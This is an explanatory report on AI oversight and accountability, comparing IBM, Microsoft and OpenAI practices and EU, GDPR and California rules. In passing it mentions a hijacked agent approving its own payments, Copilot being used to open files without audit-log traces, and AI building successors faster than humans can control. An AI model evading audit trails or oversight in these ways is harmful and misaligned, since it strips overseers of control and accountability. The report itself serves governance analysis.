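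IBM's clearest use of human in the loop in the strict sense is a product it developed with Yubico, which makes physical security keys, and Auth0, which makes login software. Naveen Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, co-wrote Yubico's description of it, published around March 2026. The product lets routine actions through and holds risky ones, like the shop's $200 gate. When an action is high-risk, such as a transfer of $500,000 to a named supplier, Auth0's software sends the details to the person with authority to approve it. For the most sensitive actions, that person must tap a security key.

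The tap proves that a particular person was present and approved that request, and an attacker can't reuse the approval for another request. Companies would typically require approval for large transfers, payments to new recipients, access to very sensitive documents, and changes to critical software. Kaul and Yubico explicitly advise against having people approve every action.

This would stop a hijacked agent from approving its own payments, and the company would always know who approved each one. But the tap wouldn't show whether the approver understood the transfer or had time to check it. The record could even make the moral crumple zone worse, because it would be strong evidence against the person who tapped the key without showing that a manager had sent her 200 requests that day.

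Most of these statements are compatible because they apply to different risks. Routine actions can go ahead, high-risk ones wait for a person, and someone is accountable for the whole arrangement. Only LaMoreaux's "any use of AI" clearly conflicts with the 2023 paper, and her narrower version removes most of the conflict.

IBM uses two different tests for when to involve a person, and they can conflict. Chahal and the Yubico product base the choice on how much is at stake, while the fraud case bases it on whether a person would improve the decision. Both tests give the same result for a password reset, which is minor and which nobody needs to check. They give different results for a decision that could do serious harm but that people judge badly, such as whether to ignore an alert that has one chance in 1,000 of being a real fraud. A person should approve that decision under the first test,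 but under the second, requiring approval would waste time.

The shop could face the same choice if its agent had to spot stolen cards among thousands of ordinary refunds. It should follow the second test only if it has measured how well its employees spot them, and it should keep checking a random sample in case the agent gets worse. Without that evidence, the shop could too easily excuse cutting staff by claiming that people wouldn't catch the stolen cards anyway.

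### "Accountable, not immune to liability"

In September 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made three recommendations on AI regulation, which IBM's *From principles to practice* repeats. He said governments should regulate risky uses of AI rather than algorithms, support open innovation rather than license AI developers, and make those who create and deploy AI "accountable, not immune to liability".

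In Daily Tribune's *IBM urges gov't to craft smart AI regulation*, Krishna gives one example for deployers of AI and one for creators. He argues that a company that uses AI for employment decisions shouldn't be able to escape a discrimination charge by blaming the software, and that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm it may cause. Neither example depends on whether a person approved the decision.

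IBM's slogan sounds tougher than its detailed policy. Montgomery (2023), then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, explained the policy to the US Senate in June 2023 in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*. She opposed extending to AI the protections of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. But she said AI didn't need a new liability framework, because courts could mostly work from existing common law. She wanted regulators, rather than private lawsuits, to enforce any new AI rules, and federal law to override similar state laws.

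Suppose a shop's hiring software rejects an applicant because of her age. IBM's policy would still let her sue under existing discrimination law. If a new AI law also required the shop to assess the software's risks and the shop hadn't, only a regulator could act on that failure. IBM opposes both special protection for AI companies and new ways for injured people to sue them.

This position suits IBM's business. In *IBM CEO*, an October 2023 interview, Krishna acknowledged that the rules he supported would expose IBM to legal risk. He said the risk was limited, partly because IBM mostly builds models for other companies, which have their own financial reasons to obey the law. Consumer products such as ChatGPT are open to a much wider range of users. Rules that hold deployers accountable would put much of the burden on IBM's customers and give them a reason to buy its governance software.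 Contracts can shift more of the burden to customers. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* quotes a warning from the research firm Gartner that some software suppliers disclaim liability for what their AI produces.

IBM's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at where it would draw the line between creator and deployer, which it has mostly left to the courts in its public statements. That interest doesn't make its position wrong. A deployer often knows more about how it uses a system than the creator does, and a blanket immunity would have protected IBM too.

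IBM probably still holds the position in 2026, although it now talks more about keeping regulation light. Krishna repeated the slogan in April 2025. That October he told Axios, in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, that existing fraud and consumer protection laws could cover deliberate misuse of AI, and that he was sorry an attempt to block state AI laws had failed. Both views match what Montgomery told the Senate. In a 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, Krishna supported "light guardrails" that let the government step in when it has evidence that something may be too dangerous.

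Chahal made the most direct statement from 2026. Sharma asked him whether the company that built the model, the one that integrated it or the one using it bears ultimate responsibility when an agent's decision causes legal, financial or physical harm. He replied that responsibility is "distributed based on who did what". This is consistent with holding both creators and deployers accountable, but a customer wrongly refused a refund wouldn't know from it which of them to sue.

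## How Microsoft and other companies frame the two principles

Microsoft's accountability principle is "People should be accountable for AI systems." *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, an outside guide for financial firms, quotes it as the last of the company's six AI principles, after fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, and transparency. Unlike the line from IBM's supposed training manual, the principle sets no limits on which decisions computers can make. It also doesn't specify which people are accountable or to whom.

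### Accountability as the bedrock

In the foreword to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), the company's president, Brad Smith, called accountability "the bedrock for everything else" among the principles. He wrote that people must be able to oversee machines effectively, and that those who design and operate machines must be accountable to everyone else. He summarized both ideas by saying that AI must always remain under human control.

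The short version leaves something out, because a person can have control without being accountable. An employee with a stop button has some control over the refund agent even if nobody ever asks why she did or didn't press it. And "everyone else" can't question anybody unless an institution does it for them. Smith addressed this in the next paragraph, arguing that people who design and operate AI can't be accountable unless the rule of law applies to what they do. The rule of law provides a forum in Bovens's sense, since courts and regulators can demand explanations and impose consequences.

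The paper's main proposal for keeping control was the "safety brake". Operators of AI systems that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic, would have to build in a way to stop those systems, as engineers do with lifts and high-speed trains. The government would make sure operators tested the brakes regularly. A brake puts a person on the loop rather than in it. Traffic lights would be useless if someone had to approve every change, but a city still needs to be able to switch the system off.

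Smith also wanted the law to divide duties according to what each company controls. Under his plan, existing laws would mostly cover applications, while a new agency would license the most powerful models and set obligations for the data centres that run them. IBM's chief executive agreed that AI developers should be accountable but opposed licensing them. Licensing might have suited Microsoft, which could more easily afford to comply than a small competitor could.

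### The 2022 Standard

By then Microsoft had turned the principle into rules for its product teams. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard, released in June 2022, set five goals under accountability (Microsoft, 2022). The last column below is written as if Microsoft were building the shop's refund agent.

| Goal | What the team had to do | A question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
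| A1: Impact assessment | Assess the effects on people early, get reviewers' approval before development starts, and update the assessment at least once a year | Who suffers if the agent wrongly refuses a refund? |
| A2: Oversight of significant adverse impacts | Check whether the system is a Restricted Use, which has special rules, or a Sensitive Use, which goes to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Could the agent cut someone off from something essential? |
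| A3: Fit for purpose | Show that the system solves the problem, and set release criteria for each type of error | How many wrong refusals are acceptable? |
| A4: Data governance | Set requirements for the data and check every data set against them | Do the records include customers in places with slow post? |
| A5: Human oversight and control | Identify who will oversee the system and test whether they can | Can an employee spot a wrong refund and stop it? |

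Much of this resembles the internal audit Raji and colleagues proposed two years earlier, although A3 also applied after launch. If new evidence showed that a system didn't work for one of its intended uses, the team had to either withdraw that use and tell customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

Human oversight was therefore one part of accountability, as Microsoft also said when it launched the Standard. Under A5, a team had to record who would operate, oversee and control the system after release, and what each person was responsible for. The team then had to design the system so that these people could interpret its behaviour, know when and how to override or interrupt it, and stay aware of automation bias.

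The team also had to test whether the overseers could do all this in realistic conditions, using a version of the system close to the final one. For the refund agent, the team could add forged receipts to an ordinary day's queue and count how many of the resulting refunds the employees stopped. This is the most valuable requirement in A5, because oversight that seems adequate in the design can fail badly in use. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had a clear way to refuse dangerous commands, and about six in seven approved them anyway.

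A5 did not require anyone to approve each action. The shop could have met it by having an employee watch refunds go out, with the power to halt them, as long as tests showed that she noticed the bad ones in time.

A5 had some gaps even as a rule about oversight. If a system missed its release criteria, the team had to consult the reviewers and plan how to manage the problem until the system met them, but A5 didn't require the team to delay the launch. The overseers could be "stakeholders", a term broad enough to include a customer's whole IT department. Where another company controlled the screens that overseers would use, Microsoft's team only had to give that company guidance.

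The people who could question a team under these goals were also mostly Microsoft employees. Customers received documentation about what a system was for and how well it worked. This transparency would help them ask good questions, but the five goals gave them no right to an answer.

### The Standard after 2026

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard, with one chapter for developing AI and, for the first time, another for deploying it. The deployer chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, either for its own staff or for the public. A team must study the developer's documentation, assess what could go wrong in this particular use, and record the remaining risk and why it chose to go ahead. It must also provide ways to override or halt the application and train the people who supervise it. The recorded reasons matter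 most for accountability, because a board investigating a failure will want to know why the team accepted the risk.

Microsoft still gives Sensitive Uses a special review. These include systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft carried out more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features. In its 2023 paper, the company reported almost 150 in the previous 11 months, so the yearly number has nearly tripled. But the count doesn't show how often a review changed or stopped a product, which might be better evidence of accountability.

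Smith and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that sits above the reviewers and holds quarterly oversight meetings. The company's responsible AI leaders also regularly brief a committee of the board. These senior people could hold a product team to account, though they also answer for the company's sales.

Microsoft recommends requiring human approval before agents take sensitive or irreversible actions. It sells tools that let customers decide which systems each agent may use and which actions need a person's approval. Its own products differ in how much approval they require. Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites, lets users watch and take over, so they are on the loop. Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and manage calendars in a company's Microsoft 365 account, needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything,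 unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions.

That exception could be small or very large. If a manager writes "accept Tuesday's meeting", asking her again would only add to approval fatigue. But if she writes "tell our suppliers that deliveries will be a week late" and Cowork treats that as permission to send, 40 suppliers could receive an email she has never read, perhaps with the wrong date in it. She would have approved contacting them without approving the message. It would be safer to accept advance permission only when the instructions determine what the agent will send and to whom.

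Microsoft's human resources department offers a clearer example of a human in the loop. Its advisers answer employees' questions about benefits and policies, and Copilot summarises the cases and drafts replies using information for 120 countries. The advisers remain responsible for reviewing and finalising the replies. The department reported a 20% increase in cases handled, and 72% of advisers used the tool each month. Neither figure measures how many bad drafts the advisers caught, so the increase may have come from good drafts or from advisers no longer reading them closely.

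Microsoft's Ask Microsoft agent answers customers' questions about products, prices and licences without human approval, and passes them to human staff when needed. The team behind it runs automated tests on the agent and halts deployment if the results are too poor. When Microsoft's engineers write code with GitHub Copilot, the company says people may approve the AI's suggestions, review only high-risk changes, or rely on automated checks that refer problems to a person. Microsoft seems to choose the form of oversight according to the risk, as IBM does. A wrong answer about someone's parental leave could do more harm than one about a software licence, although a licensing mistake could also be expensive for a business that buys thousands of licences.

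One incident in the 2026 report shows how much a deployer's accountability can depend on the developer. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft had a second, more detailed set of records, and it searched more than 90 million log entries to check whether anyone had done this. It found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the log. If a customer's files had leaked this way, the customer could have been unable to explain what had happened without Microsoft's help, even with a named owner, a diligent board and a policy of checking the log every day.

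### A sponsor for every agent

Microsoft has also built accountability into software. Its Entra service controls who can sign in to a company's systems, and Entra Agent ID gives each AI agent its own identity, like an employee's. According to Microsoft's documentation, creating an agent identity requires a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about its lifecycle.

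At the shop, the head of customer service might sponsor the refund agent. She would decide whether the shop still needed it, justify its access to the billing system and renew that access when it expired. If the agent began paying strange refunds at night, she would judge whether this was normal and could disable the agent. She couldn't change its settings or passwords. That is the job of a technical "owner", usually a developer or IT specialist, though having an owner is optional.

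Separating the two roles is good security, since an attacker who stole the sponsor's password couldn't reconfigure the agent. It also leaves the sponsor with less authority than an accountable person should ideally have. She can stop the agent, but if its refund limit is one of its settings, she has to persuade someone else to lower it.

The scheme does plan for the person in charge leaving, which is one of the most common ways to lose accountability. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* explains that when a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to their manager. The company can also set up notices that prompt someone to choose a more suitable successor. In another post, Microsoft says the aim is to ensure that every agent "always has an accountable human".

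But the manager may never have heard of the agent. If she leaves too, the sponsorship could pass to her own manager, and after enough departures, a vice-president could be sponsoring 60 agents whose purposes nobody remembers. An inherited sponsorship should be temporary. The shop could have the agent's access expire after 30 days unless the new sponsor reviews the agent and agrees to keep it running.

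The rule for new agents has a similar weakness. If a user creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, the user becomes the sponsor by default. This prevents a blank field, but the creator is often the wrong person. A developer who builds the refund agent may know nothing about refund policy and have no say over whether customer service keeps using it. According to its documentation, Microsoft expects the sponsors of published agents to come from the teams that use them, but the default doesn't transfer the role to those teams. When software creates an agent without a user, the software has to name the sponsor, so a person could become accountable for an agent without having agreed to it.

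An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including as many as five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's powers. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) presents sponsorship as the way to answer the question "who is responsible for this agent?" A group helps when someone has to disable an agent at 3 a.m. and one sponsor is asleep. But if 80 people are sponsors, the organization again faces the problem of many hands. It would do better to name one accountable sponsor and use the others as backups.

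Microsoft automates so much of this because it expects so many agents. In *Surfing the AI Wave*, Simons (2025), who led Microsoft's identity business at the time, compared agents to a school of fish rather than pets. He wrote that companies would have thousands or even millions of agents, "so manual oversight isn't possible". He was talking about managing agents' identities and access, not approving their actions, but the argument applies even more strongly to actions because each agent may take hundreds a day.

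Whether he is right depends on which end of his range a company is at. If it has 5,000 agents and 250 suitable sponsors, each sponsor has 20 agents. Spending half an hour on each agent every quarter would take her 40 hours a year, which is feasible. With a million agents, she would have 4,000, and the same reviews would take 8,000 hours a year, about four times a full-time job. Entra also lets companies approve a template, called a blueprint, whose settings are inherited by every agent made from it. Disabling the blueprint shuts down all those agents. A sponsor could realistically answer for a few blueprints. She would then be accountable for a type of agent, and would need automated monitoring to alert her when one agent behaved differently from the rest.

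Choosing a sponsor well provides only half of what Bovens meant by accountability. The software identifies the actor and requires her to justify requests for access, but the company still has to decide who will question her about the agent's results and what happens if she has no good answer.

### Microsoft and IBM compared

| | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The people who design and operate AI. Each agent in Entra Agent ID must have a sponsor. | Whoever signs off on using an agent and its automated governance. Users, deployers and developers are accountable too. |
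| What needs approval | Sensitive or irreversible actions. Copilot Cowork accepts permission in advance. | High-risk actions, such as large transfers. Managers make the final decisions on pay. |
| What the company says about liability | The law must apply to those who design and operate AI. | Those who create and deploy AI should be "accountable, not immune to liability". |

IBM makes someone accountable for the decision to rely on an agent, while Microsoft makes a sponsor accountable for the agent itself. Under IBM's approach, the person who signed off can explain why she chose to rely on the agent, but her approval may be out of date once the developer changes the model. A Microsoft sponsor stays accountable through every change but may have had no part in the original decision. The shop could combine the two approaches by having the sponsor sign off before launch and again after any major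 change.

IBM has been blunter than Microsoft about liability. In his foreword, Smith treats AI as subject to the law but doesn't discuss who should compensate an injured customer. A business that wants to know what Microsoft would pay for has to check Microsoft's terms and indemnities.

### OpenAI and the user in control

Companies that buy from Microsoft or IBM have managers who can act as sponsors or sign things off, but a person using ChatGPT at home has no one else to do this. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that she would be "always in control", meaning that the agent would ask her before "actions of consequence" and that she could stop it at any point.

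Under this promise, the user is in the loop for consequential actions and on the loop for everything else. Suppose she asks the agent to book a hotel with free cancellation. It looks at 30 hotels, misreads several cancellation policies, rejects the best hotel and asks her to approve a payment for another. She controls the payment, but she could have stopped the agent when it misread the policies only if she had been watching, and most people use an agent so that they don't have to watch.

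The arrangement also makes the user both operator and approver. If she approves the wrong hotel, she will probably blame herself, even though OpenAI built the system that decides which steps are important enough to show her. The promise covers what the user can do, but a promise of accountability would also cover what OpenAI owes her when the agent asks too late or omits something she needed to know.

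Companies use similar language in their plans for much more capable systems. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made "humanist superintelligence" the division's goal. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human intelligence, and Suleyman says his version is designed to "keep humans in control".

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 this language became the subject of a public quarrel. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that people would do so and, in many cases, should, if it was safe.

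The report also drew on several years of remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he told The New York Times that where lives and safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

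Rival executives had been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

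Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which he described his view as mixed. He said more autonomy was clearly desirable in many cases and would save lives, but society might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI's role in building more powerful AI.

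Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction fairly well, since a life-critical case could be a car avoiding a crash. What his essay says about the economy fits badly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

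The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Nobody quoted here wants AI to rule, and all of them run companies whose agents take at least some steps without approval. Amodei would give up having a human in the loop for some tasks but keep AI accountable to democratic institutions. His critics' statements are compatible with that, since a phrase like "agency over the future" is too general to settle whether an agent may pay a $30 refund without approval.

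The difficult cases are tasks that also involve governing people. An AI system that decides claims for disability benefits from start to finish is exercising the state's power over the people who apply. The comparison with self-driving cars, which supporters of handing over decisions often make, is weaker here because people disagree about who deserves help. They broadly agree on what a crash is, so they can compare the number of crashes with and without a human driver, but no safety record could settle whether the system decides claims better than an official.

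Amodei's remark about staying in charge even when people decide worse gives a reason for human decisions in such cases that IBM's two tests leave out. IBM's executives and researchers ask how much is at stake and whether a person would improve the result. Voters may choose a worse budget than an AI system would, but they have a right to choose it. The same reasoning could justify keeping an official in charge of benefit claims even if she made slightly more mistakes. She would have to decide the claims herself, because approving whatever appears on her screen adds no legitimacy, and claimants would have to be able to challenge her.

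Amodei also accused some rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. He said they repeated slogans such as "human control and agency" "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). According to Constantin, Suleyman sided with him against the slogans, although "keep humans in control" sounds much like one. The accusation is partly fair, since the slogans are too vague to tell one company's agent from another's. But OpenAI promised to ask permission before consequential actions, and Microsoft's Cowork usually asks before it sends anything. Anthropic's August switch to automated checks in its coding agent may well have made users safer, but it also clearly moved away from having a human in the loop.

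Amodei's proposed limit on AI building AI will test all of these companies. He wants meaningful human supervision of that work, because AI that builds its own successors too autonomously could improve faster than people can control. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model. Engineers can't carefully approve every line at that pace. To supervise the work meaningfully, they would need to understand the important changes well enough to explain them to someone outside the team, and have the authority to stop a training run when they can't.

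## What laws and standards require of each

Few laws require a person to approve what an AI system does. Most duties that apply before harm occurs require companies to make oversight possible, assign responsibility, or tell people when a machine makes a decision about them. The table sorts the main rules by the principle they put into practice.

| Rule | What it requires | Principle | Status in December 2026 |
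|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Human oversight in general | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people must confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them | Human in the loop | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must assign overseers, keep logs and report problems | Mostly human accountability | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
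| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations may leave important decisions solely to a machine only in certain cases | Encourages a human in the loop | In force |
| California's automated decision rules | Businesses must offer notice, an opt-out and access to information when no human is involved | Encourages a human in the loop | In force, with compliance due by January 1, 2027 |
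| UK Senior Managers Regime | Named executives must take reasonable steps to keep their part of a financial firm within the rules | Human accountability | In force |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations should allocate responsibility and require approval at important points | Both | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations should assign roles and manage risks across the lifecycle | Mostly human accountability | Voluntary |

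### Oversight by design

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are products or safety components that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranked the shop's job applicants would be.

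Article 14 covers how the developer designs such a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
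- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Approval is not on the list, so the shop's arrangement could still satisfy Article 14 if the ranking tool rejected applicants immediately while an employee watched and could reverse its decisions. She would then be on the loop. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so approval may be right for some systems, but the Act doesn't make it the general rule. The European Parliament had warned in an opinion that having a human in the loop as a corrective "is not feasible in all cases".

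Baum and colleagues argue that limits set before an agent starts work are also compatible with Article 14. That seems right as long as the limits come with other controls. A spending cap restricts what an agent can do, but it doesn't help an overseer stop the agent or interpret its output.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act does require human approval for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a football club lawfully uses it to spot banned fans at the gates, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before the club turns anyone away because of it.

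A second person helps most if the two judge independently. Then, if each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, both confirm only 16%. If the second person sees the first one's answer and always agrees, they both confirm 40%. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. The club would therefore do well to hide the operator's answer from the other checker.

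EU or national lawmakers can waive the check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The exception is awkward because a wrong match can lead to an arrest, and the London police mentioned earlier greatly overestimated how often their system's matches were correct.

Police face a separate restriction when they use such a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must ask for permission beforehand or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The permission must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. If permission is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data. The permission covers the use of the system rather than each match, and a search can start before permission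 is granted. Police also may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

### What deployers must do, and when

The European Commission's *Article 26* would require the shop, as the deployer, to assign oversight of its hiring tool to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The shop would also have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It would have to tell affected employees and their representatives before using the tool at work, and tell applicants that they were subject to it.

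If the shop had reason to think the tool posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to stop using the tool and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. These duties put part of human accountability into law, since the shop has to keep evidence and report to an outside body that can act on it. But Article 26 doesn't require a named executive to answer for the decision to use the tool. The shop could assign oversight to a junior recruiter and leave it unclear who had chosen the software.

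None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products.

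The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish technical standards for the Act. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), authorities will presume that a company following the published standards has met the duties they cover. Meanwhile, companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a guideline that explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

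### Can a law make people aware of their bias?

Article 14 may be the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that it gives the job of dealing with this bias largely to the wrong company. The developer must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes. For example, the developer of the hiring tool can put a warning on every screen, but it can't stop the shop from giving one tired recruiter 300 applications to review before lunch.

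Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Article 26 as making deployers responsible for the causes of automation bias they control, because a competent, well-supported overseer would need to know about the bias. The text doesn't say this explicitly. They also worry that developers will treat their own duty as just sending a notice, which they think would fall short because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

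A developer could also guard too strongly against automation bias. The Act names that fault but not its opposite, algorithm aversion. To be safe, the developer might design the hiring tool so that recruiters override it too often. The resulting mistakes would hurt the shop, and good applicants might miss out on a job.

Proving a violation would be hard. One bad decision rarely shows that a recruiter trusted the tool too much, because she might have made the same mistake without it. Repeating her work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check what the recruiter knew about automation bias and whether the timestamps on her decisions suggest that she was paying attention.

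Sometimes nobody can say which decision was correct. Suppose the developer states that the tool should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and it picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The tool has missed its target, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on numerical thresholds. If the recruiter lets the result stand, a court may struggle to tell whether she trusted the tool too much or made a defensible judgement.

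### Checklists and experiments

The standards will have to define "effective" oversight in a way an auditor can check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two extremes in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or the auditor could watch overseers at work and measure how many bad outputs they catch.

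The checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every box and still have overseers who miss nearly everything.

Experiments measure what matters, which is how often a person catches errors, but they require much more work. If the recruiter catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points either way would take more than 90 planted errors, and the result would apply only to that recruiter and that version of the tool. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often a company should repeat such tests, or whether new staff or a software update should trigger one.

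They suggest combining the two, using experiments when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. It would be better to require at least a small experiment for the most dangerous uses, even when the checklist looks fine. A test with 20 planted errors can expose an overseer who catches only two, though it can't distinguish a good overseer from a slightly better one.

Without testable standards, small businesses may avoid useful systems because they can't tell whether they comply, while other companies may claim that almost any arrangement complies. After something goes wrong, a company can nearly always explain why its oversight seemed the best available option. Companies could guard against this by writing down beforehand what share of errors overseers should catch and what will happen if overseers catch fewer.

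### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

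The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review comes after the decision, so it doesn't put a human in the loop.

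The word "solely" creates an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. If the shop's tool rejects applicants automatically, the shop has to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22, but if a recruiter clicks "reject" for each applicant, the shop can argue that the article doesn't apply. It would have a human in the loop, but the applicants would be no better off and might lose the right to demand a proper review.

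Regulators have tried to close this gap by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator repeated in 2025 that a token gesture isn't enough, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*. The UK rewrote its version of the rule in 2025 so that a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

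In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge they had.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or their weights. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

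The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The later involvement of someone at the bank therefore didn't take SCHUFA's score outside Article 22.

The court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant wouldn't be able to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one, because it wouldn't have made an automated decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling addresses this version of the problem of many hands by giving the company that holds the information a duty to explain.

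Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A recruiter might be fully trained, know about automation bias and have the power to overrule the tool, yet follow its ranking nearly every time. This reading fits the court's reasoning about circumvention. But the case concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the court didn't decide what happens when a single company has both the tool and the reviewer. It also set no figure for how often someone must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it.

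A high rate of agreement doesn't show on its own whether a recruiter is really reviewing the tool's output, since a careful recruiter would also agree with an accurate tool. Better evidence would be whether she reads the applications, has information the tool lacks, and changes the outcome when the tool is wrong.

### California's definition

California's rules create a similar incentive, but the regulation itself defines human involvement. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) made the rules effective on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions, which cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare.

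The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. As quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a human is involved only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
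- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This requires much more than having someone click a button. A recruiter who never opens an application fails the second condition, even if she is well trained and can overrule the tool.

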